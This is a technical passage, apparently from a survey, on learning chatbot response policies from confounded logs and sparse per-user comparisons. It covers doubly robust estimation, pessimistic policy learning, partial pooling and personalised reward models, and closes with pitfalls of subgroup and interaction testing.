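Athey and Wager turn these scores into a method for learning a rule:

1. Split the users into several groups of equal size, called folds.
2. For each fold, fit the outcome and propensity models on all the other folds.
3. Use those models to compute a score for each user in the fold that was left out.
4. Choose the rule $\pi$ in the policy class that maximises $\frac1n\sum_i(2\pi(X_i)-1)\,\hat\Gamma_i$, where $\pi(X_i)$ is 1 or 0 depending on which response the rule gives.

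Assigning response 1 to a user adds the user's score to the rule's total, and assigning response 0 subtracts it. The last step is therefore a weighted classification problem. A user who scores $-2.4$ is labelled "response 0" with weight 2.4, and one who scores 0.6 is labelled "response 1" with weight 0.6.

Fitting the models on other folds is called *cross-fitting*. Without it, a flexible model could partly memorise a user's outcome. The gap between actual and predicted outcome would then be artificially small, and the correction would be too weak.

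The method tolerates fairly inaccurate models because their effect on the result depends roughly on the product of their errors. With 10,000 users, sampling noise in an average is on the order of 0.01. If each model has a typical error of 0.1, the product is also about 0.01. A developer can therefore use machine learning methods whose errors shrink more slowly than the noise in an average, provided that both models keep improving as data accumulate.

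Under these conditions, regret falls at the square-root rate described in the previous section, and the bound is less sensitive to poor overlap than Kitagawa and Tetenov's. Their bound is inversely proportional to the lowest propensity of any user, while Athey and Wager's depends on the variance of the scores, which averages over users. Suppose that 99% of users got their response by coin flip and the other 1% had only a 1% chance of response 1. Compared with coin flips for everyone, Kitagawa and Tetenov's bound would be 50 times as large, while the variance factor in Athey and Wager's would be only about 11% larger if effects are small. However, Athey and Wager assume that all propensities exceed some fixed minimum, and their guarantee applies only to large samples.

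### A test with a known answer

Athey and Wager applied the method to GAIN, a Californian programme that gave welfare recipients education and help with finding work. Their data cover 19,170 people in four counties. Each county chose at random who became eligible immediately, but the probability of being chosen ranged from 0.50 to 0.86 across counties, and typical incomes also differed. Athey and Wager pooled the counties and left county out of the adjustment, which made the data confounded. They could then check their results using the true propensities.

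The outcome was average quarterly income over nine years. A plain comparison of eligible and ineligible people gave an estimate of $208 for the programme's effect. Doubly robust scores based on 28 characteristics, such as education and previous earnings, gave $141, close to the $146 estimated with the true propensities.

In learning whom to treat, Athey and Wager set the programme's cost at $140 per person per quarter. At that cost, treating everyone was about as good as treating no one, so only targeting could produce a gain. Each rule was a decision tree in which a person's treatment depended on the answers to one or two yes-or-no questions.

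| Method | Estimated improvement | Check using true propensities |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse-propensity weighting, two questions | $73 | $55 |
| Doubly robust, one question | $65 | $50 |
| Doubly robust, two questions | $98 | $81 |
| Model of individual effects, any rule | $95 | $80 |

By Athey and Wager's formula, each of these figures is the difference between following a rule and doing the opposite for everyone. That is twice the gain over assigning responses by coin flip, although they describe the figures as improvements over random assignment. On the check, the best tree gains about $40 per quarter over a coin flip. The standard errors in the table are $26 and $28, so the ranking of the methods is suggestive at best. The check does show that the estimates from the confounded data were $15 to $18 too high.

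Athey and Wager also relearned the rules ten times, leaving out a tenth of the people each time. Six of the ten one-question trees assigned treatment to high-school graduates, and the other four to people with children. The doubly robust two-question trees were reasonably stable. With inverse-propensity weighting, most of the relearned rules gave a different decision from the original for a noticeable fraction of people.

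The application also shows that a characteristic can help correct for confounding even if the rule doesn't use it as an input. White registrants were more likely to be eligible (81% against 76%) and had higher incomes without the programme. Athey and Wager used race and gender to compute the scores, but excluded both from the decision trees because the law forbids using them to allocate the programme. A chatbot developer could likewise use age to compute the scores but exclude it from the rule.

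### Learning from comparisons

Chatbot developers often have comparisons instead of ratings. In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) adapt the method to comparisons. Each record contains a request $X$, two responses $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ that an existing model (the *reference policy*) wrote independently, and a choice $Z$, which is 1 if the rater preferred $Y_1$ and 0 otherwise. Xu and colleagues aim to estimate a new policy's *total preference*, the chance that a rater prefers its response to one from the reference policy.

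A preference model $\hat g(x,y,y')$, such as a Bradley-Terry model, predicts the chance that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$. It takes the place of the outcome model. The propensity becomes the probability that the reference policy writes a particular response. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the probabilities of the two recorded responses under the new policy $\pi$, each divided by its estimated probability under the reference policy. The contribution of one record is

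$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(X,y,Y_1)+\hat g(X,y,Y_2)\big]+\tfrac12\,(w_1-w_2)\,\big(Z-\hat g(X,Y_1,Y_2)\big).$$

The first part is the preference model's prediction of how often raters would prefer the new policy's responses to the two recorded ones. The second part corrects this prediction using the rater's actual choice. Suppose the reference policy writes terse and detailed answers equally often and the new policy is always terse. Raters prefer terse to detailed 70% of the time, but the preference model predicts 60%. Half of the responses the new policy is compared with are also terse, and it is preferred in half of those comparisons, so its true total preference is $0.5\times0.5+0.5\times0.7=0.6$. The preference model alone would give 0.55. With the correction, a comparison between the two styles contributes 0.95 if the rater picks terse and $-0.05$ if not, and the average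 over all records is 0.6.

To train a chatbot, Xu and colleagues maximise this estimate minus a penalty for departing from the reference policy. They prove that the gap in total preference between the best policy in the class and the learned one is at most of the order

$$\beta+\sqrt{\frac vn}+\frac vn+\Big\|\frac{\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}-1\Big\|\cdot\|\hat g-g\|.$$

Here $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, $v$ measures the flexibility of the policy class, and the last term is the typical error in the reference policy multiplied by that in the preference model. The bounds for standard methods include only one of these errors, but it isn't multiplied by the other. If both errors are 0.1, the product is only 0.01. The error that matters is in the reward model for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a chatbot against that model, and in the reference policy for direct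 preference optimisation (DPO), which doesn't use a reward model. But the bounds are upper bounds with unknown constants, so they don't prove that the doubly robust method does better in a given case.

Xu and colleagues tested double robustness on film reviews, using an automatic sentiment classifier in place of human raters so that they knew the evaluated policy's true total preference, 0.681. They tried each combination of right and wrong preference models and reference policies. The wrong preference model was a random number, and the wrong reference policy was a model that had not been fine-tuned on reviews. When both were wrong, the error was large and barely improved beyond 800 comparisons. It was much smaller when either was right, and close to zero with 1,500 comparisons when both were right.

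The method beat seven variants of DPO at summarising Reddit posts, winning 57.5% to 98.5% of comparisons. Xu and colleagues think the variants did worse because they used the wrong reference policy, since the available one had learned from a filtered part of the data. The results were less clear for dialogue, where the version with a Bradley-Terry model won 57% of comparisons against PPO and was about level with DPO. A version with a more general preference model did best. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, judged the comparisons, so the results don't show how satisfied users would be.

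### What adding user types would require

Total preference is an average over raters. The learned policy can adapt to any information in the request, but otherwise, like a single reward model, it favours the response that raters prefer most often. Double robustness makes the estimate of this average more reliable but does not change what the average measures.

A developer who wants to tailor responses could add the user's type to the request. The preference model would then predict each type's choices, and overlap would have to hold within each type. This condition is easier to meet if the old chatbot ignored type, because its propensities are then the same for everyone. But if it gave detailed answers only 5% of the time, evaluating a policy that always gives them to novices requires weights of 20 on those answers. If the old chatbot guessed who was a novice and treated novices differently,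 they may rarely have received some styles.

Useful data can also shrink quickly. Suppose the developer has 20,000 comparisons, 1,000 for each of 20 types. If the reference policy writes detailed answers 5% of the time, only 9.5% of pairs contain one answer of each style. That leaves 95 informative comparisons per type, and a standard error of about 5 percentage points for each type's preference. Pooling all the types would give 1,900 informative comparisons and a standard error of about 1 point. The bound also becomes looser with separate types, because choosing a separate policy for each of the 20 makes $v$ 20 times as large.

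The developer should also determine each user's type from information available before the response. A terse answer may lead an expert to ask basic follow-up questions, and classifying the expert as a novice because of those questions would introduce a new bias.

### What double robustness can't repair

Both models can fit the log perfectly and still produce a wrong estimate if a confounder is missing. Suppose the developer in the first example knows nothing about users' expertise or requests. The correct propensity of a detailed answer is then 65% for everyone, and the correct predicted satisfaction rates are 61% for detailed answers and 50% for terse ones. The doubly robust estimate is an 11-point advantage for detailed answers, which is the error the developer wanted to remove.

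Jin and Syrgkanis propose supplementing the log with a small randomised experiment that measures how people rate different outputs when they haven't chosen the model themselves. The developer then runs each candidate model on stored requests and uses those ratings to predict how people would rate its outputs. They prove that these two steps are enough to estimate each model's value, and the log only helps to reduce noise. The proof assumes that a model's output depends on the recorded request and not on hidden facts about the user, so it doesn't cover multi-turn conversations shaped by things the log doesn't capture.

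They tried this on news summaries, with simulated user choices and scores from a language model. Recommending a model from 20 randomised ratings alone gave a regret of 0.0170, compared with 0.0128 using 2,000 confounded ratings. With 200 randomised ratings, regret fell to 0.0121, slightly better than the 0.0123 from 20,000 confounded ones. But a doubly robust correction can make estimates worse when it relies on so few users. On average over samples of 100, 200 and 800 randomised ratings, it reduced the error of value estimates based on the log from 0.048 to 0.039, but raised the error of those based only on the experiment from 0.084 to 0.161.

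Both models may also be wrong, perhaps because they lack the same variable, and the doubly robust estimate can then be further from the truth than the outcome model's. In the earlier calculation, the true difference was 0.3 and the outcome model estimated 0.1. If the estimated propensity is 0.95 instead of the correct 0.8, the average score, which is the doubly robust estimate, is 0.58.

Overlap practically vanishes for long texts if the developer treats each text as a separate response. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a new policy makes each token of a 200-token answer 5% more likely than the old policy did, the weight for that answer is $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000. Weights average 1 over the old policy's responses, so most other weights must be close to zero. Xu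 and colleagues assume that the weights have an upper limit, and in practice they cap extreme ones. Capping makes the estimate more stable but can bias it.

A developer can instead describe texts by a few features, such as length, tone and accuracy, and require overlap only for combinations of features. This assumes that the features capture everything that affects people's ratings. The method also works poorly if the features nearly always occur together. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained reward models on responses scored for truthfulness and for following instructions, then tested them on responses where one score tended to be high when the other was low. Accuracy was 64.5% when the two scores were uncorrelated in training, but 57.8% when their correlation was 0.9. On new examples like the training data, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, so testing on such examples would hardly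 have revealed the problem.

### Being pessimistic about rarely tried responses

Poor overlap is especially harmful when a developer picks the rule with the highest estimate, because an imprecisely measured rule can get the highest estimate by luck. Suppose a log contains 1,960 users who got terse answers and 40 who got detailed ones, assigned at random. If the true satisfaction rates are 65% for terse answers and 60% for detailed ones, detailed answers will still have the higher observed rate about a quarter of the time.

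Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Policy learning "without" overlap*, recommend choosing the rule with the highest estimated value after subtracting a margin for uncertainty. The margin $m(\pi)$ is larger for rules that use responses the log rarely contains. In the example, if two standard errors are subtracted from each satisfaction rate, the chance of wrongly choosing detailed answers falls below 2%.

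The guarantee has a short proof. Suppose that every rule's estimated value $\hat V(\pi)$ is within $m(\pi)$ of its true value $V(\pi)$. Let $\hat\pi$ be the rule chosen and $\pi^*$ the best one. Then

$$V(\hat\pi)\ge\hat V(\hat\pi)-m(\hat\pi)\ge\hat V(\pi^*)-m(\pi^*)\ge V(\pi^*)-2m(\pi^*).$$

The middle step holds because $\hat\pi$ has the highest value after the subtraction. Regret is therefore at most twice the margin of the best rule, however badly the log covers the others. The corresponding bound for the usual method is twice the largest error of any rule. Jin and colleagues also show that if the log covers the best rule poorly but a slightly worse one well, the method does nearly as well as the slightly worse rule.

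The drawback of the pessimistic method is a bias towards whatever the old chatbot did. If detailed answers actually satisfied 70% of users in the example, picking the higher average would select them about three quarters of the time, but the pessimistic method would do so only about one time in five. In Jin and colleagues' simulations, pessimism helped when the log covered the best responses well, but both methods did poorly when it rarely contained them. If the old chatbot nearly always gave a certain type of user poor responses, the pessimistic method can keep choosing those responses.

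The size of the margin is also hard to choose. With 2,000 users and two responses, the margin in Jin and colleagues' theorem would exceed 1, the largest possible difference in value, even if a coin flip had assigned the responses. In practice, they recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one whose rules do best on held-out data. On 33 real datasets with simulated logs, this approach beat the usual method in many cases, and the gains were clearest when the process that created the log had stopped exploring fairly quickly.

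Pessimistic learning also needs known propensities, whereas Athey and Wager's method can estimate them but needs good overlap. An old log with unknown propensities and poor overlap meets neither requirement. Developers can avoid this problem by recording the probability of each style when the chatbot chooses one, and by occasionally giving each type of user the style they don't usually get. In the example, if the chatbot gave detailed answers to a random 5% of experts, experts' average satisfaction would fall by only 0.01, and no expert would need a weight above 20.

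## How can a system learn from many people when each gives few comparisons?

In the examples so far, each type had at least 100 users. If every user is a separate type, there is very little data for each. PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot responses, has about five conversations per person. To learn one person's preferences from so little data, a system also has to use data from other users.

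### The two extremes

Suppose a developer wants to know how often each user prefers a terse answer to a detailed one. The rate averages 60% across users, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Each of 1,000 users has made five comparisons.

The developer could fit a separate model for each user, which here means taking the user's own average. This estimate is unbiased but has high variance, with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.2. A single model for everyone would predict 60% for each user. It has almost no variance because it uses 5,000 comparisons, but it is biased for anyone who differs from the average, and its typical error is also 0.2.

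With five comparisons per user, separate models and a single model both have an error of 0.2. With 50, the separate models' error falls to 0.06, while the single model's doesn't change.

### Partial pooling

*Partial pooling* combines the two. Let $\bar y_i$ be user $i$'s own average over $n$ comparisons, $m$ the average over all users, and $w$ a weight between 0 and 1. The estimate of the user's true rate is

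$$\hat\theta_i=w\,\bar y_i+(1-w)\,m.$$

Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the true rates between users, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of one choice around the user's own rate. The expected squared error is

$$w^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+(1-w)^2\,\tau^2.$$

The first term is the variance from the user's few comparisons, and the second is the squared bias from treating the user as average. Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives the best weight:

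$$w=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/n}=\frac{n}{n+\sigma^2/\tau^2}.$$

A yes-or-no choice with an average of 0.6 has a total variance of 0.24. In the example, differences between users ($\tau^2$) account for 0.04 of this, leaving 0.20 for $\sigma^2$. The ratio $\sigma^2/\tau^2$ is therefore 5, so the population average gets the same weight as five of the user's own comparisons. It would get more weight if users differed less.

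| | Users differ a lot ($\tau=0.2$) | Users differ little ($\tau=0.1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on own average, 5 comparisons | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Weight on own average, 50 comparisons | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Estimate for a user who chose terse 1 time in 5 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Estimate for a user who chose terse 10 times in 50 | 0.24 | 0.33 |

With $\tau=0.2$, partial pooling reduces the typical error from 0.2 to 0.14 for users with five comparisons, but only from 0.063 to 0.060 for users with 50.

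A better estimate doesn't always lead to a better choice of style. Suppose that users' rates of preferring terse answers follow a beta distribution, a common model for proportions, and that each user has made five comparisons. If users differ little, giving each one the style they chose more often matches their preference 57% of the time, which is worse than the 60% from giving everyone terse answers. Partial pooling also achieves 60%, because it gives nearly everyone terse answers. If users differ a lot, partial pooling and following each user's majority both achieve 64%, out of a possible 69%. Their estimates differ but nearly always fall on the same side of one half, so both methods usually choose the same style.

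The developer can estimate $\tau$ from the same data. With $\tau=0.2$, the users' averages over five comparisons have a variance of 0.08. Noise contributes $0.20/5=0.04$ of this, and the rest is $\tau^2$. This works well with many users, even if each has made few comparisons, but it fails if each has made only one. Single choices with an average of 0.6 have a variance of 0.24 however much users differ, so they contain no information about $\tau$. The developer also has to record which comparisons came from the same person.

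### What different designs share

A real reward model has to score any text, so one number per user isn't enough. Typically, an existing model turns each request and response into an *embedding*, a list of perhaps 4,096 numbers. Five comparisons are too few to estimate a user's preference for each of those numbers. The main designs all reduce what the system has to learn about each user, but they assume different things about what users have in common.

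*Clustering* assumes that users fall into a few groups whose members share the same preferences. In the version Park and colleagues analyse, each user joins the group whose reward model makes their comparisons most probable, and each group's model learns from all its members' comparisons. Using more groups reduces bias but increases variance.

*Low-rank* designs assume that everyone cares about the same few qualities but weighs them differently. User $i$'s reward for response $y$ to request $x$ is

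$$r_i(x,y)=\sum_{j=1}^k w_{ij}\,\phi_j(x,y),$$

where the $k$ base rewards $\phi_j$ are the same for everyone and only the weights $w_{ij}$ are personal. If one base reward measured brevity and another the use of plain words, a busy beginner might weigh both heavily. The system learns the base rewards from data, and they needn't correspond to anything so easy to name, since different sets of base rewards can produce identical predictions.

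*Prototype* designs describe each user as a blend of a few typical users. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) represents a user by an "ideal point", and the user prefers whichever response lies closer to it. Each ideal point is a weighted average of $K$ prototypes.

In *user embedding* designs, a neural network converts a user's past comparisons into a list of numbers, which the reward model takes as an extra input. These designs all assume that one network can interpret everybody's comparisons. They need no further training for a new user, but the evidence conflicts on how well they use additional data. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, found that one such method, variational preference learning, hardly improved as new users supplied more comparisons. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, found that it improved steadily.

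*Meta-learning* assumes that a few comparisons can lead from a good common starting point to each user's preferences. Cai and colleagues' method, meta reward modelling, combines meta-learning with low-rank rewards. During training, it adjusts the weights from the common starting point using some of a user's comparisons, then tests them on the user's other comparisons. It changes the starting point and the base rewards to improve the test results. The starting point plays the role of $m$ in partial pooling, and limiting the adjustment to one small step keeps each user's weights close to it.

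### How much data each user has to provide

Park and colleagues provide an early theoretical result on the benefit of sharing. Suppose there are $N$ users with $n$ comparisons each, embeddings of $d$ numbers, and $k$ base rewards that are linear functions of the embedding. Leaving out constants, logarithms and a factor for how well the data cover good responses, each user's regret is at most of the order

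$$\sqrt{\frac{k^2d}{Nn}+\frac{k^2}{n}}.$$

The first term comes from errors in the base rewards and shrinks with everyone's data, while the second comes from errors in the user's own weights and shrinks only with that user's data. If $d$ is 4,096 and $k$ is 2, the first term is about $16/n$ with 1,000 users and $0.16/n$ with 100,000, but the second is $4/n$ in both cases. Park and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee regret below the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$, so other people's data can't fully replace a user's own.

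A similar bound holds for a new user who arrives after the system has learned the base rewards. Both results assume that users' weights vary in all $k$ directions. If nearly everyone feels the same way about jargon, the data contain little information about how a dislike of jargon affects people's choices.

Park and colleagues' bound for clustering shrinks more slowly with the number of comparisons per user, $n$, at a rate of $n^{-1/4}$ instead of $n^{-1/2}$. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as many comparisons per user instead of 4. They attribute the slower rate mainly to their method of proof.

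Chen and colleagues prove that with enough users, the number of comparisons each must provide grows with the number of prototypes. In an earlier result without prototypes, it grew with the embedding size, $d$. But the new result requires on the order of $d^2$ users, which is about 17 million for embeddings of 4,096 numbers and far more than experiments have used.

| Design and data | Data for the shared part | Data from each new user |
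|---|---|---|
| Prototypes, Reddit summaries | Raters with constructed preferences | 10–20 comparisons |
| Low-rank, simulated users | 1,000 users, 45 comparisons each | 9 comparisons |
| Low-rank, PRISM | 643 users, about 4 comparisons each | About 4 comparisons |
| Low-rank with chosen questions | Comparisons labelled by user | 10–20 comparisons |
| Few-shot preference optimisation | Over 1 million synthetic preferences | A few comparisons |
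| Meta reward modelling, PRISM | About 640 users, about 3 conversations each | About 3 conversations |
| Meta reward modelling, Reddit summaries | 20 users, 100 or 150 comparisons each | 50 comparisons |

The tests that needed the fewest comparisons per person mostly used preferences with a simple structure. On the Reddit data, Chen and colleagues correctly predicted 91.6% of new users' choices after ten comparisons from each, compared with 92.8% for users in the training data. But these preferences were artificial, with one group preferring longer summaries and the other shorter ones, so a few comparisons were enough to tell which group a user belonged to.

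Bose and colleagues simulated users whose preferences were weighted combinations of ten existing reward models, the same structure that a low-rank design assumes. With the most diverse users, their method predicted 93.3% of new users' choices, compared with 86.4% for a single model. They also reported 71.0% on PRISM, where the single model achieved 61.0% for new users. When Cai and colleagues reran the comparison, the low-rank method achieved 63.1% for new users, the single model 64.2%, and the prototype method 61.4%.

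Cai and colleagues attribute such results to overfitting, because these methods learn each user's weights from scratch. Meta reward modelling reached 64.9% accuracy for new users with the same embeddings as most of the other methods, but 63.1% without the meta-learned starting point. With newer embeddings, it reached 65.2%. With about three conversations per user, the shared starting point prevented personalisation from making predictions worse, but it improved on a single model with the same embeddings by less than one percentage point. These tests measured how well the models predict choices between existing responses, not whether personalised models write better responses than general ones.

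Choosing each comparison based on a user's previous answers can also reduce the data needed from that user. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) do this with low-rank rewards in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. Their system selects the pair of responses for which the predictions of the still-plausible weights differ most. If earlier answers show that a user likes brevity but not how they feel about jargon, the system might offer two equally short responses, only one of which contains jargon. The researchers report that 10 to 20 answers are enough to estimate a user's weights.

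Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) put a user's earlier comparisons in the language model's prompt in *FSPO*. Their method, few-shot preference optimisation, trains the model on many users to predict the next choice from those comparisons, so its weights don't need updating for a new user. Real comparisons would be difficult to collect in sufficient numbers, so they generated over a million with language models. They point out that $N$ yes-or-no choices can distinguish at most $2^N$ kinds of user, which is 32 for five choices and 1,024 for ten. Real choices are noisy, so the practical limit is lower.

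### The tutoring study

Most of these experiments test a model after it has learned the shared part. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, October 2026) also measures performance during that learning, starting with no preference data. Students come to an AI mathematics tutor one at a time and ask 24 questions each. A language model plays the students, based on short profiles such as "engineer with a deadline". For each question, the student chooses between answers in two of six teaching styles: rigorous proofs, worked examples, guiding questions, analogies, a short cheat sheet, and numbered steps with encouragement.

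If the best style for a question has utility $U^*$ and the two styles shown have utilities $U_1$ and $U_2$, the regret is $2U^*-U_1-U_2$. The system must show two different styles, so even with perfect knowledge its regret would equal the gap in utility between the best and second-best styles. Puech and colleagues subtract this gap to get the *excess regret*. A method's score is the percentage by which it reduces excess regret compared with choosing pairs at random.

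The CODuel method describes each student with seven numbers. Six measure how much the student likes each style in general, and the seventh measures how closely the student's choices follow another model's ratings of which styles suit the question. After each student finishes, CODuel fits a *mixture prior* to all the completed sessions. This prior combines several bell-shaped distributions, each with its own average and spread, to describe how preferences vary between students. Each new student starts from this prior, which makes the method a form of partial pooling with several possible averages instead of one. Each choice the student makes then updates the estimates within each distribution and the probability that the student belongs to it.

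Puech and colleagues tested the methods on three groups of 350 students, using students and topics that had played no part in the design. One group followed eight new hand-written profiles. Students in the other two groups had randomly combined traits, such as a preference for short answers or a formal tone, and those in the last group also had quirks such as disliking numbered lists.

| Method | New profiles | Combined traits | Traits and quirks |
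|---|---|---|---|
| One model for all students | 17 | 31 | 33 |
| Separate learning for each student | 30 | 27 | 28 |
| Clusters of students | 22 | 38 | 38 |
| Learned average with a fixed spread | 23 | 37 | 38 |
| CODuel | 48 | 44 | 46 |
| Best linear rule for each student, found in hindsight | 85 | 81 | 82 |

Using one model for everybody works better than learning about each person separately on the two groups with combined traits, but much worse on the hand-written profiles. Those profiles differ more from each other, so their average predicts each one less well. CODuel beats both approaches on all three groups, removing 44 to 48% of the excess regret.

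The number of distributions in the mixture matters less than their spread. With a single distribution whose spread CODuel learned from the data, excess regret was 7% higher on the hand-written profiles but about 2% lower on the other two groups. With a single narrow distribution, it was 9 to 30% higher. This fits the one-parameter example, where the right weight on a user's own data depends on how much users differ.

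CODuel's advantage over separate learning grew with the number of students. Its excess regret was 14 to 16% lower for the first quarter of students and 27 to 31% lower for the last quarter.

The study's main weakness is that no real students took part, and the same language model produced both the choices and the utilities used for scoring. On 204 comparisons, the model's choices matched those of two of the researchers 74% and 73% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 70% of the time. CODuel also came first when a different model judged the answers, with scores of 53 to 59. This suggests that the ranking of methods doesn't depend on using one particular model, but real students might share less structure, or a different kind, than simulated students built from written traits.

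### When users have nothing in common

Pooling information across users can do harm when their preferences are unrelated. Puech and colleagues tested this in a simulation of 300 users with independent preferences. All the other methods that pooled information across users had 48 to 207% more excess regret than learning separately for each user.

CODuel guards against this with what Puech and colleagues call an evidence gate. For each user who has finished, the gate compares how well the shared prior and separate learning predicted that user's choices. CODuel uses the shared prior only if it has predicted better on average, by more than half a standard error, over at least eight users. In the simulation, CODuel did about as well as separate learning when it used the gate, but without the gate its excess regret was 13% higher than with separate learning.

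They also made a second negative control from the tutoring data by shuffling the names of the styles separately for each student, so that one student's liking for proofs carries no information about whether the next student will like them. CODuel stayed within about 1% of separate learning on these data, with or without the gate. Removing the gate made little difference on the three main groups and reduced excess regret by 1.5% on the group with combined traits. The gate therefore seems to be a safeguard that does little harm to performance, though only the simulation shows a clear benefit.

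### A new user who resembles nobody

The gate can't protect an unusual user, because it checks whether sharing has helped past users on average. The system's design determines how it treats someone unlike any earlier user.

A clustering system assigns each person to the group that fits best, even if none fits well. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed prototype model won't work for users outside the range its prototypes span. For example, if a model has two prototypes, one representing a preference for 50-word answers and the other for 150-word answers, it can represent any preference between the two. Someone who wants 400 words will get at most 150, even after thousands of comparisons.

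A low-rank model can't represent a preference that its base rewards don't measure. If the base rewards cover only length and tone, no set of weights will express a preference for cited sources. Choosing questions carefully doesn't help, because the system uses them to find the weights, not to discover missing base rewards.

Partial pooling can eventually learn any rate in the one-parameter example, but a prior that is too narrow makes it slow. Suppose a new user always picks the detailed answer. The system will switch from terse to detailed answers after five comparisons if its estimate of $\tau$ is 0.1, but only after 54 if its estimate is too low, at 0.03.

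The tutoring study shows that knowledge of earlier users can transfer poorly to new ones. Puech and colleagues built a reference method that had the preferences of the eight profiles used during development and tried to identify which profile each student followed. It scored 54 when students with those profiles asked about new topics, but only between 23 and 33 with new students. On the new hand-written profiles it scored 23, below the 30 from learning about each student separately.

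CODuel handles this problem better because it keeps learning from new students and always reserves some probability for a student unlike any before. After $n$ students, this probability is at least $20/(20+n)$, or about 5% after 350. It rises from 5% to 50% once the new student's choices are about 17.5 times as probable under the broad distribution used for unfamiliar students as under the learned distributions. If the broad distribution gives each actual choice a probability of 0.5 and the learned ones give it 0.3, this takes six choices, a quarter of a session.

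It is hard to recognise unusual users any faster. Suppose a shared model predicts 70% of most users' choices correctly, but only 50% for one user in 20. After five comparisons, the model will have made three or more errors for half of the unusual users, but also for 16% of the typical ones. Only about 14% of the users with that many errors are unusual.

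## How can one tell that a difference between user types is real?

In 1988, the ISIS-2 researchers divided the patients in their trial of aspirin for suspected heart attacks by star sign. *Current misconception 3* (Peto, 2011) reports that within a month, 804 of the 8,587 patients in the aspirin group had died of vascular causes (9.4%), compared with 1,016 of the 8,600 in the placebo group (11.8%). But aspirin seemed not to help patients born under Libra or Gemini.

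| Star sign | Deaths with aspirin | Deaths with placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Libra or Gemini | 150 | 147 |
| All other signs | 654 | 869 |
| Everyone | 804 | 1,016 |

The researchers did this to show how misleading subgroups can be. They looked at all twelve star signs and combined the two with the worst results. Among Capricorns, aspirin seemed to halve deaths. With only about 150 deaths per sign, chance alone would produce a similar spread. If aspirin works equally well for everyone, the worst of the twelve signs should show roughly no benefit and the best a reduction of about 40%.

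Doctors have acted on unreliable subgroup results. *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses* describes a 1978 study of 585 patients, only 179 of them women. The study suggested that aspirin didn't prevent strokes in women who had recently had a transient ischaemic attack, or "mini-stroke". American regulators approved aspirin for this purpose only in men, and didn't include women until 1998.

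### Testing the difference itself

A common mistake is to test each group separately and conclude that the groups differ if only one result is statistically significant. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, lists this among the likely reasons so many studies seem to find interactions.

Suppose that terse answers satisfy 10 percentage points more experts than detailed answers do, and 6 points more novices. Each gap has a standard error of 4 points. Only the experts' gap is significant at the usual 5% level, which requires a gap of more than 1.96 standard errors. But the gaps differ by only 4 points, and the standard error of that difference is $\sqrt{4^2+4^2}\approx5.7$. An *interaction test* divides the difference by its standard error, which gives 0.7 here, so there is no real evidence that the groups differ. If two groups have the same true gap and each has a 50% chance of a significant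 result, exactly one of the two results will be significant half of the time.

Even an interaction test is misleading if researchers choose the groups after seeing the results. Comparing Libra and Gemini with the other signs gives a difference of about 2.5 standard errors, which would normally count as significant. But even if star signs make no difference, the two worst-looking signs out of twelve will, on average, be about 2.1 standard errors worse than the rest.

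Tailoring also needs a crossover, which is an interaction large enough that the gap between two response styles has opposite signs in the two groups. If the groups are equally large, with an average gap of $m$ and a difference of $d$ between their gaps, the gaps are $m+d/2$ and $m-d/2$, which have opposite signs only if $|d| > 2|m|$. A smaller interaction can disappear when researchers measure gaps as ratios instead of differences, but a crossover shows up on both scales. For example, if terse answers cut dissatisfaction from 60% to 30% among experts and from 20% to 10% among novices, the gaps differ by 20 points, but dissatisfaction halves in both groups.

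### How many users it takes

Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, explains why interactions are so hard to detect. If half of $N$ users get each style and outcomes have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the standard error of the average gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2}+\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2}}=\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt N}.$$

With two equal groups, the interaction compares four averages, each based on a quarter of the users. Its standard error is

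$$\sqrt{4\times\frac{\sigma^2}{N/4}}=\frac{4\sigma}{\sqrt N},$$

which is twice as large. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample, detecting an interaction as large as the average gap takes four times as many users. If the interaction is half as large, it takes 16 times as many. Gelman considers half a reasonable default, though the right figure depends on the subject.

An 80% chance of a significant result requires a true effect of about 2.8 standard errors. The numbers below are for a chatbot experiment where about half of users are satisfied, so $\sigma$ is 0.5. A positive gap favours terse answers.

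| Experts' gap | Novices' gap | Users needed to detect the average gap | Users needed to detect the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 5 points | 784 | 3,136 |
| 12.5 points | 7.5 points | 784 | 12,544 |
| 15 points | −5 points | 3,136 | 784 |

Only the last row has a crossover, and its interaction is the easiest to detect because it is the largest. But the developer also needs to confirm that novices prefer detailed answers. Detecting their 5-point gap takes 3,136 novices, or 6,272 users in total. This total is eight times the number of users needed to show that the groups differ.

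If the developer stops at 784 users in the second row, the chance of detecting the interaction is only 10%. Estimates that are significant and in the right direction will then average 17 points, when the true interaction is 5 points. Gelman advises researchers in this position to accept the uncertainty instead of looking for significance.

Differences are harder to detect when one user type is rare. If novices are 5% of users instead of half, detecting a 10-point interaction takes about 16,500 users instead of 3,136.

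### Searching through many types

A developer who tests 20 unrelated user characteristics at the 5% level has a 64% chance of finding at least one significant interaction even if none of them matters. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the significance threshold by the number of tests. Each result must then be significant at the 0.25% level, which requires about 1.9 times as many users for the same chance of detecting a real difference.

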